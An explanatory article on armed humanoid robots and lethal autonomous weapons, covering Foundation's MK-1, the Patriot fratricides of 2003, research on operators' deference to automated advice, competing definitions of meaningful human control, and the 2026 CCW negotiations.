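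Mike LeBlanc, Foundation's co-founder and a former US Marine, told Time there is "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". That is a good argument for sending machines on deadly missions, but it applies just as well to tracked robots as to humanoid ones.

Humanoid robots are poorly suited to carrying supplies. The MK-1 can carry 20 kilograms and costs $100,000, or $5,000 per kilogram of capacity. A hypothetical tracked robot that carried 200 kilograms and cost $20,000 would come to $100 per kilogram. The MK-1 would need ten round trips to move 200 kilograms to a position one kilometre away. The trips would take over three hours at top speed without a rest, and the robot would be visible to any drone overhead.

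Foundation says the MK2 can carry 91 kilograms, which would cut the ten trips to three. But the robot also has to stay on its feet. Suppose it falls on average once every 5 kilometres on broken ground. The chance of at least one fall on a 2-kilometre round trip is:

1 − e^(−2 ÷ 5) ≈ 33%

If a humanoid robot falls and can't get up, someone has to recover an 80-kilogram machine from a place the army wanted to keep people away from. A tracked vehicle can also overturn, but this is less likely because it is low and doesn't need to balance.

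Despite Ukraine's interest in humanoids, Amir (2026), in *Ukraine wants combat humanoid robots*, expects simpler wheeled machines to prevail for now because of cost and technical limits. That seems right, since tracked and wheeled robots already carry machine guns in Ukraine, and a mounted gun can be fired without hands. Four-legged robots can climb stairs and are harder to knock over. That leaves humanoids with work that needs both legs and hands, such as going upstairs and opening a door, or driving a truck that nobody has converted to remote control.

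### FEDOR and China's humanoids

Russia had shown an armed humanoid nearly a decade earlier. In April 2017 Dmitry Rogozin, then deputy prime minister, released video of a robot called FEDOR firing a pistol from each hand at a row of targets. He said Russia was not creating a Terminator. FEDOR had begun as a rescue robot, and it could copy the movements of an operator wearing a special suit. The video didn't show that its software could find a target or decide whether to shoot it.

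FEDOR went to the International Space Station in 2019 rather than into combat. Its developers later concluded that its design was poorly suited to space, partly because long legs are of no use on a spacewalk.

China makes more humanoids than any other country, but there is little public evidence of military trials. The clearest government purchase is a contract worth 264 million yuan (about $37 million), announced by the Chinese maker UBTech in November 2025, to put humanoids at border crossings with Vietnam. Their jobs were to include guiding travellers and carrying out inspections. The contract is not for weapons or with the army, and no confirmed order from the Chinese armed forces has turned up.

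The Chinese military is at least thinking about humanoid robots. In July 2025 its newspaper, PLA Daily, published an article that called for research into the ethics of military humanoids and warned that faulty ones could kill indiscriminately. Civilian robots that dance or box on Chinese television show how much robots' balance has improved, which is useful to an army, but they aren't evidence that an army is using humanoids.

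### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 six robot makers promised not to arm their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They were Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and China's Unitree. They also said they would try to check how customers planned to use the machines. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence.

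Foundation was established about two years after the 2022 pledge and never signed it, although OODA Loop's *AI-powered soldiers* describes the company as "breaking ranks" with the makers who did. The American company Ghost Robotics hadn't signed either, and one of its four-legged robots had appeared with a rifle at an army trade show in 2021.

In May 2024, Chinese soldiers displayed four-legged robots with rifles on their backs during an exercise with Cambodia. The robots looked like Unitree models, but the company has denied selling to the military. They could be Unitree's even if the denial is true, because anyone can buy such a robot through a dealer and bolt a gun to it. Manufacturers have little control over who ends up owning their robots.

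The pledge also depends on what counts as general-purpose. Foundation offers its technology for both manufacturing and defence, and the same robot could hold a drill or a rifle. Unlike a four-legged robot with a gun bolted on, a humanoid may need no modification to be armed, so an inspector who found it unarmed would learn little about how it might be used.

### If someone gives the robot a gun

There is no public evidence that the MK-1, FEDOR or any Chinese humanoid has selected a target by itself. The MK-1's reported work in Ukraine was non-combat, so it had no targets to select. Foundation says it supports defence uses in which a human keeps the final decision on force. An armed MK2 would be semi-autonomous if the operator both picked the target and made that final decision. This is how the company wants people to use the robot, but no armed version has been made public, so the claim cannot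 be tested.

The operator would see the scene mainly through the robot's cameras. Inside a building, they may see a dark room with people in it, some perhaps hiding from the fighting. Video alone may show that someone is holding an object but not what they intend to do with it. A microphone and loudspeaker would let the operator question the people in the room.

The operator could have very little time to decide whether to shoot. Someone 4 metres away who runs at the robot at 4 metres per second reaches it in one second, and a half-second video delay takes up half of that. A soldier in the same doorway might shoot to save their own life, but the robot's operator is not in danger and can wait to see whether the person is just running for the exit. At worst, waiting loses a $100,000 robot. This is the best argument for sending a humanoid in first, but it only works if commanders accept losing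 robots.

The tunnels in the Israeli proposal would make that restraint difficult. Rock and soil block radio signals, so the operator could lose contact within a few turns while the robot's software kept it walking. A cable would preserve the operator's control, but it could snag on corners. Without a cable, the designers would have to program the robot to stop, turn back or carry on alone if it lost contact. A robot allowed to carry on and shoot the people it found would be an autonomous weapon, and the tunnels might hold hostages as well as fighters.

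## Meaningful human control: definitions, evidence and rules

"Meaningful human control" is the phrase that campaigners and many governments use for the control people must keep when software takes over parts of an attack. Article 36, a British organisation named after the treaty article that requires states to review new weapons, introduced the phrase in April 2013. The British government had promised to keep its weapons under human control, and Article 36 wanted that promise made specific. It proposed that international law require meaningful human control over each individual attack.

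Heather Roff and Richard Moyes explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing paper for Article 36. Almost everyone objects to a machine that applies force with no human control at all. But a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, isn't really in control. People disagree about how much more than a button press meaningful human control requires.

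### Three readings

The strictest definition of meaningful human control requires a person to approve every attack. The roboticist Noel Sharkey ranks human control in five levels. At the highest level, a person studies a target before starting an attack. At the middle level, software picks the target and a person approves it, and at the lowest level nobody is involved. Sharkey thinks even the middle level is too weak, because people tend to accept the software's choice.

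This reading is easy to state, but the word "attack" is ambiguous. One approval could cover a single missile or 20 drones sent against targets spread over several kilometres. The rule would also forbid the automatic mode of the Phalanx, which few states want to ban. It sets no standard for what the person approving the attack must know.

On a broader reading, meaningful control depends on whether people had enough knowledge, time and authority throughout the planning and use of the weapon. Roff and Moyes look for predictable and reliable technology, accurate information for the user, timely human action with a chance to intervene, and accountability afterwards. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre gave a similar list in a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They warned against holding new weapons to a standard that older ones never met. Bomber crews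 in the Second World War, for example, often knew very little about who their bombs would hit.

Under this broader reading, a commander can exercise much of the control before launch, for example by choosing a small search area. This fits how navies use the Phalanx, where crews control the gun mainly through its settings. The drawback is that control becomes a matter of degree, so two lawyers could agree on every fact about a launch and still disagree on whether a 90-minute-old reconnaissance picture was "enough".

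The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven took a different approach in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They adapted a theory of moral responsibility and arrived at two conditions:

- Tracking: the system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- Tracing: its actions must trace back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible.

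Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. The fighter software that pulls a jet away from the ground meets both fairly well, although nobody approves each pull-up, because it responds to what matters to the pilot and its engineers understood it thoroughly. A drone that attacks vans because they look like army vans meets the tracking condition poorly, even if an operator approves the attack. A decent operator would hold fire on seeing children climb out of a van, but the software cannot respond to that.

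Tracing can fail when knowledge is divided between people. For example, a developer may know the recogniser's weaknesses but not where the army will use it, while a commander knows the district but has had only half an hour's training on the drone. Neither knows enough to foresee the recogniser's mistake.

The philosophers' account best explains why control matters, but it would be the hardest for an inspector to apply, because people disagree about which reasons are relevant and it is unclear whether software that responds to those reasons 95% of the time is good enough.

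### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The United States has avoided the phrase "meaningful human control" in its policy. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has instead required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 working paper for the UN talks in Geneva, US officials explained that they preferred "judgment" to "control" because an operator could control every function of a weapon and still approve its suggestions by reflex, with hardly any judgment. A commander could also exercise judgment without control, by thinking hard about where to send a homing weapon that nobody can steer after launch.

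The evidence on Patriot crews supports that distinction, but the word "appropriate" weakens the standard. US officials hold that the right level varies with the weapon, the setting and even the function within one weapon, so there is no fixed minimum. The department that wants the weapon also decides what level is appropriate for it.

The directive's detailed requirements are stricter than its slogan. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or request more human input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and see its status. In practice, these requirements are fairly close to the reading based on knowledge, time and authority, although US policy allows a person to exercise all of the required judgment before launch.

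A Harpy sent to search for air-defence radars shows how far the standards diverge:

| Standard | Result for the Harpy |
|---|---|
| A person approves each attack | Fails, because nobody approves the dive |
| Knowledge, time and authority | Could pass if the commander knows which radars are in the area and keeps the search short, but the lack of a later decision counts against it |
| Tracking and tracing | Mixed: people can understand the weapon well, but it doesn't respond to civilians beside the antenna |
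| Appropriate human judgment | Could pass on the strength of a careful decision to launch |

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot, a US Army air-defence missile system, can fire automatically or wait for its crew to approve a shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. A crew approved the first shot, and the second appears to have been automatic.

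On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars like the battery's own. The battery's crew fired in self-defence, killing the two men aboard the Tornado, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

Britain's Ministry of Defence published a summary of its investigation in May 2004. The software's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, and the Tornado's flight path fitted the criteria. The jet's transponder didn't identify it as friendly, probably because of a fault that its crew didn't know about. The soldiers lacked the wider air picture because some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States.

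The crew had about a minute to decide. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training had focused on generic threats rather than on those Iraq posed or on spotting false alarms. The investigators concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

This shot met the strictest interpretation of human control because people approved it. But they had no reason to doubt the label on the screen and no practice in doubting it.

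The next day, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar was tracking him and fired a missile at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt, but the incident shows that pilots now had reason to fear the system.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. Scharre reconstructs the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The system displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The crew had kept its launchers on standby as a safeguard, and a headquarters ordered it to bring them to "ready". The battery was in automatic mode, so this was enough to let the launchers fire, though the people involved apparently thought they were only preparing for a decision to fire.

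In January 2005, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, released a summary of its review of Patriot's performance. It counted nine engagements of enemy missiles in a month when coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot crews hit eleven aircraft and missiles in total, so two of them were probably friendly. That is a high proportion of the hits, although misidentifications were very rare as a share of all flights.

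The arithmetic is the same as for a recogniser searching for rare army trucks. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile:

false missiles = 41,000 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 4

share of missile alarms that are false = 4 ÷ (4 + 9) ≈ 31%

A crew that had seen the system work perfectly in thousands of cases would have no intuitive sense of that 31%. Somebody would need to tell the crew how many friendly aircraft were flying for each enemy missile.

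The board found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This approach suited a heavy missile attack, but not airspace full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator involvement and control, supported by changes to the software, displays and training. It also blamed poor identification equipment and poor links between air-defence units, so better crew training alone wouldn't have solved the problem.

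John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot for decades, studied the crews afterwards. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes a general's concern about "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". Hawley argued that people are bad at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right and stepping in during the few seconds when it is wrong. He thought the Army had treated automation as a reason to train crews less, even though supervising it takes more expertise.

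### Experiments on deference to machines

The Patriot evidence comes from one system in one war, and the crews had little time and poor information. Experiments can vary these conditions one at a time, but they are less realistic.

Holbrook and colleagues, in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), ran two experiments in which volunteers played drone operators. The volunteers saw a quick series of target pictures, each with a symbol marking it as friend or foe. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it was friend or foe. After a robot gave its own answer, they could change theirs before choosing whether to fire a missile.

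The robot disagreed with volunteers at random, yet they changed their answers in about 58% of those cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their initial answers were right roughly 70% of the time, but their final answers were right only near 50% of the time, no better than chance. Giving the robot a physical body had no effect, and making it more humanlike on screen had only a modest effect.

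The volunteers committed to an answer before hearing the advice, so the experiment also casts doubt on the popular remedy of asking operators for their own view first. But they saw each picture for less than a second and couldn't look again. With only a faint memory to rely on, they had good reason to listen to advice, whereas a drone operator with a steady video feed could look again.

If operators deferred at the same rate, approval would filter out few mistakes. Take the 20 civilian vehicles that the drone recogniser in the earlier example wrongly flagged. Suppose an operator working alone would reject 14 of them but gives way to the software in two-thirds of those disagreements:

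vehicles rejected = 14 × ⅓ ≈ 5

vehicles approved = 20 − 5 = 15

There is a person in the loop for all 20, and 15 civilian vehicles still come under attack.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), a larger study by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, found a less uniform pattern. It asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and let them revise their answers after getting advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Armies that train operators in under an hour may therefore move them from too much suspicion to too much trust.

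Both studies tested civilians, but *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino et al., 2025) tested military cadets, who played drone operators weighing the presence of enemies against the risk to civilians. They worked without AI, with an AI that favoured attacking, and with one that favoured restraint. The AI's leaning influenced their decisions in the morally difficult cases, and they reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. The restrained AI influenced them too, so deference to AI can also prevent attacks. But whoever sets the AI's leaning then shares in a decision that formally belongs to the operator.

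In a 2007 experiment, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman gave people doing a simulated targeting task help that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. When the 80% version was wrong, advice on what to do harmed decisions more than a display that only organised the information. Operators may therefore do better with a clear display alone than with one that also recommends a target. This also means that making a recommender more accurate can make its remaining errors more dangerous.

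None of these experiments reproduces combat, so their exact percentages shouldn't be applied to it. But together with the Patriot findings, they make it hard to believe that an approval button alone is a reliable safeguard. Its value depends on what else the operator can see, how long they have to decide, and whether commanders reward them for saying no.

### The case for machines that select targets

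Supporters of autonomous weapons begin their argument with human error. In July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's computer had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, while members of the crew reported it descending towards them. They had expected an attack and interpreted the data to match. If the crew had relied on the computer's data, everyone on board the airliner might have survived.

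The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do. A machine feels no fear or anger, and it can hold fire even when that risks its own destruction. Its accuracy can also be tested before a war in a million simulated checkpoint encounters, which is impossible with a frightened young soldier.

Supporters add that existing law already covers these weapons. Commanders must distinguish civilians from fighters, avoid excessive civilian harm and take precautions, whatever weapon they use. States that have joined the relevant treaty must also review new weapons for legality. A March 2026 Reuters report carried by ThePrint lists Russia and the United States among the countries that oppose new binding rules on these grounds.

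### The case against, and the replies

Opponents' first objection is that nobody can predict the attack well enough. The ICRC (2026) states in a position paper that after launch, the weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a general description of the target, so the user can't determine who or what it will hit, or exactly when and where. Supporters reply, correctly, that an artillery crew doesn't know who is standing near the target either. But shells scatter around a point somebody chose, while a searching drone can strike anywhere in its search area, and its mistakes reflect peculiarities of its training data.

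The second objection concerns judgement. The law forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can estimate how many people are in a building, but the advantage of destroying it depends on the commander's plan, which may have changed recently. Supporters can answer that a commander makes this judgement in advance by limiting the weapon to places and times where almost any target would justify the expected harm. That is a good answer for a missile over open sea but a much weaker one for a vehicle on a public road.

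The third argument is about responsibility. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that if a machine makes its own choice, neither the programmer nor the commander can fairly be blamed, and punishing the machine makes no sense. Supporters reply that the commander who launched the weapon is responsible, as with any other weapon, and that the state must answer for its forces. But war crimes generally require intent or something close to it, so a commander who relied in good faith on favourable test results may have committed no crime, even if many people died. Accidents with ordinary weapons leave the same gap, but a weapon that selects its own targets could make such cases far more common.

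Accuracy is the supporters' best argument, and it could be right for some targets. But it doesn't justify autonomy in general, because it depends on test results that hardly anyone has published. It also compares the machine with a person working alone, when the alternative is often a person who uses the same recogniser and has time to check its results.

States' recent dispute over a draft text suggests that they disagree about what existing law requires, which makes the claim that existing law is enough less convincing.

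### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, such as blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

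The December draft by the GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text* (2025), defined a lethal autonomous weapon much as the Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon. A weapon would still meet the definition if an operator had set the parameters of its targets, so a combat drone that picked its own targets within "pilot-defined parameters" would be covered.

The draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". This included limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The weapon would not be allowed to significantly change its own mission parameters without human involvement. States would also have to work against automation bias, the habit of deferring to machines. Most of these requirements match the knowledge, time and authority reading, and the draft did not require a person to approve each strike.

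The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but only after cuts to the text. An unofficial transcript, the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records delegates' reactions the following week. The group's Dutch chair called the outcome "a monumental result". Brazil's delegate regretted that the text had lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability. He also said it no longer recognised the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit, a ban Brazil considers part of existing law. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

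If the law already bans such weapons, states give up nothing by writing the ban down. Their reluctance to do so is a reason to doubt that everyone reads the existing law the same way, though they may have worried about how others would stretch the wording.

The final text kept the principle that people must exercise control and judgement. Italy's delegate said they may do so "directly or indirectly", which presumably includes making the decision before launch.

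### The ICRC's proposed bans and limits

A representative of the International Committee of the Red Cross told Al-Monitor (2026) that bans were essential for autonomous weapons that target people and for those whose effects their operators can't adequately predict. The Committee isn't asking for a ban on all autonomous weapons.

The second ban in the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) covers any autonomous weapon that is triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target description represents people. A sentry gun that fired at intruders without human approval would be illegal under it. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons wouldn't seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also expects them to spread to police forces and armed groups.

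For the remaining weapons, the ICRC wants to allow only targets that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Its example of an excluded target is a civilian bus that carries soldiers temporarily and then returns to ordinary service. The bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers and protected afterwards, but software that recognises buses can't distinguish between the two situations.

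This limit suits the technology, since software recognises tanks and radars most reliably. But armies often have lawful reasons to attack other things, such as a civilian lorry full of shells, and a person would have to select those targets. The limit also doesn't protect people near a tank, so the ICRC wants further limits on how and where armies use the weapon.

### The November 2026 conference

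The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November. JURIST reports that the conference's final document gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft an international instrument. The states will decide only after that whether the instrument will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

A clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, according to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. As the majority tried to win over Russia and the United States, the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. Delegates then spent most of the last night on the verb. At about two in the morning, the text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.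 Løvold works for Lex International, which supports a treaty, and he relies partly on what delegates told him, but his account of the result agrees with JURIST's.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*), while the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". Both descriptions are fair, because states have agreed for the first time to draft an instrument on these weapons but haven't agreed that it will be binding.

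Russia was the firmest opponent. Its delegate told the September meeting that he saw no convincing case for new restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States favoured voluntary norms. Its delegate praised the September text but asked for more time on legal and technical questions, including how existing law applies and when states should review modified weapons.

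China took a less definite position. In September its delegate supported the continued development of rules and a mandate acceptable to everyone. In a 2022 working paper, China had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but it defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover little, and few militaries would want the weapons it did cover. Such a weapon would have to be lethal, act without human control at any point, be impossible to stop, strike indiscriminately and develop through its own learning beyond what people expect.

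European governments were divided mainly over how hard to push for binding rules. Austria, Belgium and Ireland led the effort for a binding protocol with Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Switzerland also wanted binding rules but would accept a mix of binding and political commitments. France was willing to negotiate but would settle for a mandate everyone could accept. Germany wanted work on a "meaningful instrument". Britain stressed broad support and did not call for treaty negotiations in its September statement.

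Campaigners counted wide support for going further. The headline of Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* slightly overstates the count, which, according to JURIST, includes states that were only open to negotiating one. Still, 98 is a large number compared with a membership of 128.

In October, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in a committee of the UN General Assembly, according to the campaign's *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The vote shows broad concern, but those states are not necessarily ready to sign a treaty. General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind states, and the previous year's text only asked CCW members to finish their draft "with a view to future negotiation" (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

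Because the new mandate also requires consensus, Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028, as they did this time. Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must seek them outside the CCW. Treaty supporters did this with the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which they negotiated without the United States, Russia or China.

Singapore's delegate gave the main argument against that route in September, saying that a treaty without the states that build and use these weapons would hardly be effective. The mine ban offers evidence for both sides. It helped make mines disreputable and led many countries to destroy their stocks. But in 2025, with Russia still outside the treaty and at war in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states all began to leave it.
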